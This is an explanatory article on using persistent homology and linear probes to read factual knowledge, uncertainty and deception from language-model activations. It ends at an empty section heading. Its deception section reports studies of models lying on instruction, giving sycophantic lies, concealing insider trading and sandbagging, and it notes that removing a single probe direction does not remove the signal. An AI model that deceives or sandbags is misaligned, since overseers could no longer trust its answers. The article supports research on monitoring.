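# Topological Data Analysis of Factual Knowledge in Language Models

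## Facts, activations and persistent homology

Topological data analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of a set of points, including how many clusters they form and whether they surround any holes. Its main tool, persistent homology, records the distances at which those clusters and holes appear and vanish. Since about 2021, researchers have applied these methods to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These networks turn text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point.

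Researchers hope that the shape of these point sets carries information missing from a model's written answer, such as whether the model has stored a particular fact, how uncertain it is, or whether it is deliberately answering wrongly. They can also look for this information in a single list of numbers by using a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum. Comparing topology with linear probes fairly requires knowing what each takes as input, which depends on how a language model works.

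### From a prompt to activations

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes how a transformer, the type of network that underlies modern language models, computes such a prediction from the prompt.

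The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose each word here is one token, which makes five. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of d numbers. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025), which covers six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, gives 4,096 as a typical d.

The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer changes a token's vector by addition:

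new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The resulting vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or a "hidden state" in many papers. For this five-token prompt, a model with 32 layers computes 160 activations, each with 4,096 coordinates.

The attention update is the only step that moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head calculates how much weight every token gives to itself and to the tokens before it. For the last token, "is", a head might put a weight of 0.5 on "France", 0.2 on "capital" and 0.3 on the other three tokens together. The weights for one token add up to 1. The head mixes information from the five activations in these proportions and adds the result to the vector for "is". Since a token cannot draw on later ones, each head has 15 weights, which fill the lower triangle of a five-by-five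 table, including the diagonal.

The layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the vector for "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

### What it means to store or recall a fact

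Researchers write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). In the loosest sense, a model stores the fact if it completes the prompt correctly. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a stricter definition for a single MLP. The MLP receives the sum of the vectors for the subject and relation, and it stores the triplet if its output has a higher inner product with the vector for the correct attribute than with the vector for any other word in the vocabulary. The weights need not contain anything that resembles a sentence or a database row. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes recall similarly: once an activation carries the features that identify an athlete, the weights add further features such as "plays basketball".

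Geva and colleagues traced this process over a whole prompt. They took about 1,200 queries that GPT-2 and GPT-J each answered correctly, and stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a short run of layers. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. They also converted the activation at the subject's last token into a ranked list of words. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. They inferred that early MLPs first add many attributes of France to the activation at the token "France", the relation "capital" then passes to the last token, and attention heads finally copy the matching attribute there.

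Causal tracing, a different technique, gives compatible results. The experimenter corrupts the subject so that the model can no longer produce the answer, then restores activations one part at a time to see which ones recover it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied this technique to four models and found two sites in each: the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, where the MLP contributes most, and the answer position in the upper layers, where attention contributes most.

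In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At all the other layers, they substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. For most facts, in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the necessary layers had gaps between them, and a second, deeper set of layers was also enough. They point out that "retrieval" has no agreed definition and could mean either a gradual accumulation or the moment when the activation becomes sufficient. The choice of layer in a topological study is therefore an assumption, since no single layer holds the fact.

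Whether a model produces a fact it has learned can also depend on the wording of the request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on the same invented capitals, all written as statements. One copy had earlier been trained on other facts in five formats, the other only on statements. Both completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. Given the list item "- Capital of X:", the first copy produced the capital for 97.7% of the facts and the second for none. The second copy had still learned the facts, because when Jang and colleagues replaced its activation just before the answer with the one from the statement form, accuracy on the list form rose from 0 to 96.3%.

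Many topological studies plot that activation, at the last token of the prompt, as a point. It evidently depends on how the question ends as well as on what the model knows, so two sets of prompts with different phrasing could form different shapes for reasons unrelated to the facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models that write out their reasoning before answering often list related facts, and that supplying those facts to the model helps it answer. Recall in such a model continues through the text it generates, so the activations of the question cover only the start of the process.

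### The linear probe

A linear probe takes one activation h and computes the score

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where w is a list of d weights and b is a single number, the bias. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the usual form of the classifier, in which the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s into a probability. With two coordinates, h = (3, 1), w = (2, −1) and b = −4, the score is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 and the probability about 0.73.

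The weights come from labelled examples, such as activations for true and false statements. Training looks for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability on average, usually with a penalty on large weights, as in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). The language model does not change during this training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the probe to Alain and Bengio (2016) and extends it to longer text by averaging the scores of all the tokens.

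The activations with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in 4,096. The probe labels an activation by which side of the boundary it falls on. The next section covers the evidence on how accurately such probes detect truth or deception.

### Persistent homology step by step

Persistent homology starts with a set of points, called a point cloud, and the distance between every pair of them. The points can be activations or anything else, and this stage does not use labels.

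For a threshold ε, the threshold graph has an edge between any two points whose distance is at most ε. The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε adds to this graph a filled triangle for every three points that are all within ε of one another, a solid tetrahedron for every four such points, and so on in higher dimensions. As ε grows from zero, edges and triangles appear and never disappear, so the complexes form a growing family called the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

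Nearly all the work on language models uses two kinds of feature, connected components and loops. At ε = 0 every point is its own component. As edges appear, components merge, and each merger ends one of them. A loop is born when edges close a ring around a hole that no triangles fill, and it dies at the scale where triangles cover the hole. A bar is the range of ε from a feature's birth to its death, and all the bars together form the barcode. Plotting each bar as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other, gives a persistence diagram. H0 is the part of the barcode for components, and H1 is the part for loops.

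The unit square is a small enough example to work through by hand. Its four corners, (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), have six pairwise distances: four of length 1 along the sides and two of length √2 ≈ 1.414 along the diagonals.

- For ε below 1 there are no edges, hence four components and no loop.
- At ε = 1 all four sides appear together. Four components become one, so three H0 bars end here, each running from 0 to 1. The fourth bar never ends, because something always remains connected. The sides also enclose an empty square, and an H1 bar begins.
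- At ε = √2 both diagonals appear. Every set of three corners now forms a filled triangle, the hole closes, and the H1 bar ends.

The barcode therefore has three finite H0 bars from 0 to 1, one infinite H0 bar, and one H1 bar from 1 to √2.

A computer finds loops by counting. The number of independent cycles in a graph is edges minus points plus components. Between 1 and √2 that is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, and there are no triangles to fill the cycle, so there is one loop. At √2 the graph has six edges and 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 independent cycles, but it also has four triangles. The outlines of three triangles account for all three cycles, and the fourth outline is a combination of the others, so no unfilled loop remains. General algorithms do this calculation with matrices of zeros and ones.

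*Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (2026) works the same example on a larger square, with sides of √2 and diagonals of 2, and gets an H1 bar from √2 to 2. Scaling a point cloud scales every bar by the same factor, so raw bar lengths are hard to compare between two models, or between two layers whose activations differ in size. The ratio of death to birth is √2 for both squares, and Fay and colleagues include such ratios among their features.

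### Why H0 bars are the edges of a tree

The finite H0 bars can also be described without topology. Their lengths equal the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, which is a network that connects all the points of a cloud with the smallest possible total edge length.

To see why, we can take four points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and add edges in order of length. The edge of length 1 joins the first two points and ends one bar. The edge of length 2 joins the point at 3 to them and ends another. The edge of length 3 runs from 0 to 3, which are already in the same component, so it ends no bar. The edge of length 4 connects the last point and ends a third bar. The finite bars therefore have lengths 1, 2 and 4.

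The same happens in any cloud. Each new edge either connects two separate components, which ends exactly one bar at that length, or falls inside a single component and does not change H0. Going from n components to one takes n − 1 connecting edges. Triangles don't affect H0, because a triangle appears only once its three corners are already connected. Keeping the connecting edges and discarding the rest is Kruskal's 1956 algorithm for building a minimum spanning tree, and *Graphical Model-based Inference on Persistent Homology* (2025) matches its n − 1 steps one by one to the n − 1 deaths.

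An exchange argument shows that this tree is the shortest. Each edge that Kruskal's algorithm adds is the shortest one leading out of some component. A spanning tree without that edge must leave the component by another edge at least as long, so swapping the two cannot lengthen the tree. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) gives the identity as a formal theorem, but *A fractal dimension for measures via persistent homology* (2018) had already described it as well known.

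By this identity, a higher mean death of H0 bars means that the edges of a minimum spanning tree got longer on average, so the points moved further from their near neighbours. That may be an interesting fact about a language model, but simpler measures of spacing might also detect it. H1 is different because the edge lengths of the tree do not determine the loops, as Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIPS*.

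The bars also don't determine the point cloud. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves that an H0 barcode fixes the tree's edge lengths, but those edges can be arranged in many ways. Points at 0, 4, 5 and 7 have gaps of 4, 1 and 2, so they have the same barcode as the points above.

Some papers measure scale by the radius of a ball around each point instead of the distance between points, which halves every H0 bar. *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that the identity holds for any connected graph with positive edge weights, even if the weights are not true distances, provided that all the points are present from the start. This matters, for example, when the weights come from attention.

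### Turning a barcode into numbers

Two barcodes may have different numbers of bars, and a set of barcodes does not always have a well-defined average. A standard classifier needs a fixed-length list of numbers, so researchers summarise each barcode as such a list. The table gives the usual summaries, with their values for the H0 bars of the points 0, 1, 3 and 7.

| Summary | Definition | Value in the example |
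|---|---|---|
| Mean death | The average scale at which the finite bars end | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 |
| Total persistence | The sum of the lengths of the finite bars | 7 |
| Persistent entropy | −Σ p log p, where p is each bar's share of the total persistence; higher when bars are more numerous or more equal | 0.96 (the maximum for three bars is 1.10) |
| Betti curve | The number of bars that exist at each scale ε | 4 up to ε = 1, then 3 up to 2, 2 up to 4, and 1 from there on |
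| Persistence image | A grid of pixels made by plotting each bar at (birth, length), replacing it with a smooth bump weighted by length, and adding up the bumps | Three bumps at birth 0, at heights 1, 2 and 4 |

Ali, Asaad and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Vectorization Methods in Topological Data Analysis*, compared thirteen vectorization methods on three image and shape datasets. Simple statistics of the bars' births, deaths and lengths, together with the entropy and the number of bars, ranked first or joint first on all three datasets. In recognising 68 textures, they reached 93.4% accuracy, against 88.7% for the runner-up and 76.2% for persistence images. None of the data came from a language model, so the ranking may not carry over, but it lends some support to the use of simple statistics by Fay and colleagues, who reduce each pair of H0 and H1 barcodes to 41 such statistics, and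 by Jiang and colleagues, who use seven.

### Two clusters, and a ring with a centre

Barcodes and probes respond to different properties of the data, and two small examples pull them apart.

Suppose the first class of activations is the four corners of the unit square and the second class is the same square moved ten units to the right. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −5.5 separates them perfectly, giving the first class scores of −5.5 and −4.5 and the second class scores of 4.5 and 5.5. The two classes have identical barcodes, however, because a barcode depends only on the distances within a cloud, and moving the cloud does not change them. If all eight points are put into one cloud, the H0 part of its barcode has six finite bars of length 1 and one of length 9. The long bar shows that there are two well-separated groups, but not which group contains the true statements or whether the division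 has anything to do with truth.

Suppose the first class is six points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and the second is a tight cluster at the centre. No probe can separate them. The centre is the average of the six ring points, so its score is the average of their scores. If the centre scores above the threshold, at least one ring point does too, and the same holds below. *Topological Understanding of Neural Networks, a survey* (2023) uses this configuration as a standard hard case. More generally, each side of a flat boundary is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so a side that contains the whole ring also contains its centre. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) relies on this convexity in a proof about linked curves.

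The cluster's barcode has only short bars. *Exact multi-parameter persistent homology of time-series data* (2022) calculates that the ring's barcode has an H1 bar that begins at 1, the side length of the hexagon, and ends at √3 ≈ 1.73. With twelve points on the circle, the bar begins earlier, at about 0.52, and still ends at √3.

This depends on computing one barcode per class, because pooling the classes can erase the feature a study is meant to detect. Adding the central cluster to the twelve-point ring makes the loop die at about 1, because the centre is then close enough to every ring point for triangles to cover the hole. With the six-point ring, the loop would have almost no lifetime.

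The ring example gives topology a practical advantage only if activations really are arranged that way, and they may not be. *Explicit neural network classifiers for non-separable data* (2025) shows that concentric classes become linearly separable after a simple transformation that adds one dimension. An activation has thousands of coordinates, and if any combination of them tracks distance from the centre, a probe can use it. Networks also tend to create such separations themselves. In the experiments in *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020), successive layers of trained classifiers simplified the topology of entangled classes enough for a final linear step to separate them, so a probe that fails at an early layer may succeed at a later one.

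A more basic difference is that a probe scores one point, whereas a barcode describes a set. The barcode of the activation at "is" in "The capital of France is" would be uninformative, because a single point has one infinite H0 bar whatever its coordinates are. Fay and colleagues, who study malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads, train a classifier on barcode summaries to tell clean inputs from poisoned ones. Each item it classifies is a sample of 4,096 activations of one type, while the linear classifiers they compare it with label one activation at a time. Classifying a large sample is much easier than classifying a single activation, so the two accuracies do not measure the same ability. To assess a single answer, a topological method must obtain a cloud of points from that answer.

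### Which points go into the cloud

Studies of language models have built their clouds in four main ways, and the same word, "topology", refers to something different in each.

**Many prompts at one layer.** Each point is the last-token activation of one prompt. Fay and colleagues draw their samples of 4,096 activations this way. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses 750 prompts at each of five layers and repeats the measurement during fine-tuning. The shape depends on the prompts as much as on the model, so 750 questions about capitals and 750 about assorted topics could produce quite different shapes without any change in the model's factual knowledge.

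**The tokens of one prompt** can form a point cloud, where each point is one token's activation at a chosen layer, reduced to fewer dimensions. Jiang and colleagues use this cloud to detect ambiguous or contradictory questions. Each question gets its own barcode, which a detector needs, but the clouds are small. "The capital of France is" yields five points and four finite H0 bars. A loop needs at least four points in a suitable arrangement, so short questions often have no H1 bar, and one of the seven descriptors records only whether any loop exists.

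**The neurons of one model.** Here each point is a unit of the network. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) first identify the MLP neurons that appear to store a given fact. They define the distance between neurons in adjacent layers as 1/|w|, where w is the connection weight, so strongly connected neurons lie close together. Across several layers they add up the distances along the shortest path, and they treat neurons in the same layer as infinitely far apart. Clusters that persist over a long range of distance thresholds are candidates for groups that can each express the fact independently. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) instead uses 1 minus the absolute correlation between two neurons' outputs, so neurons that respond to the same inputs lie close together. Fay and colleagues plot each of the d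 coordinates as a point in a plane, with its value at one layer on the horizontal axis and its value at another layer on the vertical axis. For consecutive layers, most points fall near the diagonal, and loops form where some coordinates depart from it.

**An attention graph.** The points are again the tokens of one text, but the distances between them come from attention weights, not directly from their activations. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) take one attention head and set the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the weight between them, so a weight of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.1. These are not distances in the ordinary sense, because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. If C attends to B with weight 0.9, B attends to A with 0.9, and C attends to A with 0.01, the direct route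 from C to A has length 0.99, while the detour through B has length 0.2. H0 is still well defined, and by the spanning-tree identity it still amounts to a list of edge lengths. Every head in every layer has its own graph, so one text produces hundreds of barcodes, and the researcher has to decide which heads to use.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) builds its point cloud from the attention heads of the last 15 layers, with one point per head. Each point is the head's table of attention weights for a response of T tokens, unrolled into a vector of T² numbers. Other researchers follow one set of activations from layer to layer using zigzag persistence, a form of persistent homology in which connections can disappear as well as appear.

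## How well linear probes read truth, uncertainty and deception

A topological method is worth the extra work only if it does better than a linear probe. Probes are hard to beat on familiar data, where they can separate true from false almost perfectly for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They are often easier to beat on unfamiliar data, because a probe that does well on one dataset can do no better than chance on another, or score the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. These failures are the main reason to try other methods.

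### Training and testing a truth probe

A researcher training a truth probe on labelled statements has to choose which layer and token to read. Most studies take the last token, which can draw on the whole statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used the full stop at the end of each statement and trained a separate probe at every layer. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true. They trained on 1,116 and kept 478 for testing.

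The probe studies measure success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

A high AUROC on the 478 held-out statements does not prove that the probe detects truth, because all of them follow one template. The probe could rely on anything that accompanies truth in that template, such as how often texts mention the city and the country together. A stricter test is whether the same probe also works on a different topic or sentence form, which researchers call transfer. If one set of weights w transfers widely, it is a candidate for a "truth direction", a direction in activation space along which true statements lie further than false ones.

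### The evidence for a truth direction

The best-known case for such a direction is *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark tested LLaMA-2 models of three sizes on statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They kept the statements simple enough that the models had very probably learned the facts, and added matching sets of negations or opposites.

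Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to help choose which layer and token to probe. They had a model label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations in three places moved the answer towards TRUE: at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They looked for a representation of truth in the second of these groups, and in the 13-billion-parameter model they used the full stop at layer 15.

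They compared logistic regression with a simpler probe, whose weights are the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. The two probes can point in different directions, because the best direction for classifying is not always the one that turns a false statement's activation into a true one's. Suppose two true statements have activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), and adding it to either false point gives a true point. But the first coordinate alone does not separate the classes, since it is 3 and −1 for the true points and 1 and −3 for the false ones. The weights (1, −1) do separate them, giving both true points a score of 1 and both false points a score of −1, and logistic regression tends towards that direction.

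In the two larger models, both kinds of probe transferred well. Probes trained only on number comparisons, in both the "larger" and "smaller" forms, classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes merely detected plausible text. A negated statement can be plausible but false, as when "The city of Paris is not in" ends with "France". Probes trained on likely versus unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of negated statements.

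They then tested whether the direction affects the model's answers by adding it to the activations of false Spanish statements, subtracting it from those of true ones, and measuring the shift between TRUE and FALSE. On their scale, 0 is no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that logistic regression learned from the city statements scored 0.13 for false statements and 0.19 for true ones. The difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and 0.90, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

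This intervention is weaker evidence for truth specifically. A difference in means computed from likely and unlikely text that has no truth value scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so the test cannot cleanly separate them. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

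### Does one direction work everywhere?

A probe trained on a single benchmark can generalize poorly. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one on TruthfulQA, a popular set of misleading questions. It was 82% accurate on that benchmark but averaged 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on three other kinds, accuracy rose to about 70% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 77% for Mistral 7B. Asking the LLaMA-2 model whether the answers were correct gave 65%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered much more than the amount. Liu and colleagues see these results as support for a universal boundary between true and false, though the LLaMA-2 probe still misclassified about 30% of answers.

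How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The activations at those layers mostly carried a feature that correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. By the middle layers, a feature that tracks truth in both forms was dominant, and probes trained on plain statements transferred well to negated ones.

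Harder statements caused failures that using a later layer did not fix. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57. Prompt wording had mixed effects. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the learned direction almost perpendicular to the original one in some layers, but instructions of this kind improved transfer from arithmetic to facts.

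Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They propose that a model has many truth directions at once, some that work across most subjects and some that work for only one. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the other four. Across pairs of datasets, transfer depended almost entirely on one measure of similarity between the two probes:

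similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights. This close fit is partly expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The ordinary cosine can mislead because most of the thousands of dimensions hardly vary, so differences between the weights in those dimensions have little effect on the scores.

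All these probes treat a statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class, "neither", for statements about which the model has no information. They filled this class with statements that use invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models, standard two-class probes often labelled such statements true or false with confidence, even when an added procedure let them abstain. Their linear method, sAwMIL, searches all the tokens of a statement for the informative ones and trains one probe per class. It separated the three classes better than the standard probes did and transferred better to new topics.

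The directions for "true" and "false" were also not opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take this as evidence that models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically, but the probe design could also explain it. Each probe separates one class from the other two, so if invented names occupy their own region, both directions will tilt away from it. The "neither" probe might also be detecting unfamiliar words, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their synthetic examples need further validation.

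### Unanswerable questions and uncertainty

Some uses only require detecting that a model is about to answer without the necessary information. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave two models a passage and a question that the passage might or might not answer. At each layer and at several token positions, they subtracted the mean activation for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones. They added each direction to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". They scored each new question by the inner product of its activation with this direction.

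Within a dataset, logistic regression detected about 87% of unanswerable questions, slightly more than the direction's 82–84%. On unseen datasets, its detection rate fell by 30.2% on average, while the direction's fell by 7.4%. On the combined measure for both classes, logistic regression transferred better to only one of the four datasets, which requires combining several facts. Much of the direction's loss on new datasets came from the cut-off score. When Lavi and colleagues reset it using labelled examples from each new dataset, the direction performed within 2.6% on average of one derived from that dataset.

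The direction may represent a tendency to decline more than a judgment about the passage. Adding a large multiple of it made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. Lavi and colleagues had selected the direction for this effect, so the intervention is not independent confirmation. It carried over moderately well to questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as subjectivity, with F1 scores of 71–79% after they reset the cut-off. It did worse on questions with false premises, at 59–62%.

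Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The researcher samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same, and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of 0, while five for Paris, three for Rome and two for Naples have an entropy of about 1.03. Because sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear probe to predict from one activation whether the entropy would be high or low. Training requires the sampled answers but doesn't require knowing the correct ones, and the trained probe needs only a single run of the model.

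The probe predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did nearly as well before the model had written anything. Kossen and colleagues then used it to detect wrong answers on datasets it hadn't been trained on. It beat probes trained on correctness by 2 to 10 AUROC points, depending on the model, but did worse than the sampling methods, which need more compute. They suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness depends partly on the outside world. The approach misses errors that a model makes consistently, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0.

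More recent and much larger comparisons suggest that probes transfer poorly. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 uncertainty probes of many designs and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They scored each probe by ranking answers by uncertainty, discarding the most uncertain first, and tracking the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the best possible order, and 0 means a random one. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe is a small classifier on middle-layer activations. The baseline, which needs no training, is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer.

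| Training data | Short answers: probe | Short answers: probability | Long answers: probe | Long answers: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| A mixture without the test dataset | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

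On short answers, the only method that beat plain probability outside its training data was a hybrid that also uses the probability, and its margin was small. On long answers, neither probability nor the probe was much use, although the probe did somewhat better when Stacey and colleagues had a language model grade the answers. Linear probes still performed well when trained and tested on the same dataset. The activations evidently contained information about correctness, but the way they encoded it changed from one dataset to another.

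Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input for uncertainty probes on seven question datasets. When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, few inputs did better than raw activations and attention features, and 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. When probes were tested on other datasets, the advantage of these inputs was much smaller. Compressed features kept more of their performance, including Internal Variance, which measures dispersion in the model's internal states. For factual claims in longer texts, the compressed features still had some predictive value, but several combinations of feature and subject performed close to chance.

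Some probes transfer well. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes linear probes that detect hallucinations, meaning text that its source doesn't support. An "observer" model reads text that another model wrote, and the probe uses the observer's activations. These probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on a separate question-answering benchmark. Cut-offs were again a weak point, with many more errors on text from models that rarely hallucinate. Transfer may also be easier on this task because the observer is given the source and doesn't have to recall the fact.

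### Deception

A model that lies, unlike one that makes an error, has the right answer but gives a wrong one. Researchers have to induce a model to lie to collect examples, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect the inducement instead of the lie.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six models argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. Four were ordinary Qwen 2.5 models, and two were DeepSeek models with extra training in reasoning. To tell the two kinds of argument apart, they fitted logistic regression to the activation at the final token, following *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, about 80% for Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion, and above 90% for the DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Accuracy generally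 peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

The claim that reasoning models are easier to read rests on that one DeepSeek model, because the smaller one stayed below 70%. Small models also followed the instruction to deceive less reliably, so their examples may have been poorer even after filtering. A larger doubt is whether arguing for a wrong answer on request counts as deception, since the model is obeying its user. Boxo and colleagues accept that it may not.

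They also tested how many directions carry the information. After training a probe, they subtracted the component along its direction w from every activation, then trained another probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the largest models. Removing or monitoring a single "deception direction" would therefore miss most of the directions that carry the information.

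Ying and colleagues tested less scripted lies. They asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding a user with relevant expertise who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies. But the probes did transfer to some earlier deception tests, which include concealed insider trading and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of an ability it has.

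The same probes scored about 0.55 on a second new dataset, in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count true ones as lies. The probes would have scored near 0 if they tracked only factual truth, because they would rank these examples backwards, and near 1 if they tracked the intention to mislead, so they did neither. A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each, so a suitable direction exists, but finding it required labelled examples of each kind of lie.

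Chat training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before chat training and 0.62 after it. This matters for monitoring because people use the chat version.

### What a different method could repair

Some failures may occur because linear probes can only draw a flat boundary. Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that activations encode the truth of counting and arithmetic statements in a nonlinear form. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that, for written reasoning, logistic regression predicted the correctness of final answers less well than the paper's own probe did from the same features. However, more flexible probes do not always help. When Srey and colleagues replaced a linear probe with two kinds of neural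 network, results improved for weak features but barely changed for strong ones. The networks also generally transferred worse, probably because they learned patterns peculiar to the training data.

Topology could help with a different problem, directions that change between datasets, because rotating or moving a point cloud leaves its barcode unchanged. If wrong answers consistently produced more scattered clouds than right ones, a classifier trained on barcodes could still work where a probe's direction had turned. The relatively good transfer of Internal Variance, which measures spread without topology, gives this idea some support. However, barcodes discard position. Marks and Tegmark's plots of true and false statements show two separate groups, rather like the two identical squares in the previous section, and barcodes cannot tell such groups apart, although a probe can.

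A topological detector would still need labels to learn which barcodes indicate a lie, unless it could be trained on a substitute such as semantic entropy. It would also still be sensitive to wording. Its cut-offs would probably drift between datasets, as they did for Lavi and colleagues, because bar lengths vary with the scale of the activations. And if a model never worked out the answer to a sum, no method could tell from its activations whether a given answer is correct.

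Beating logistic regression on one benchmark would therefore be weak evidence for a topological detector. Lavi and colleagues' direction beat logistic regression on most unseen datasets, yet like logistic regression, it is only a weighted sum, with the weights chosen differently. A convincing comparison would include a difference in means and the model's answer probability, and would use datasets that none of the methods had trained on.

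## Mathematical guarantees, sampling error and computing cost

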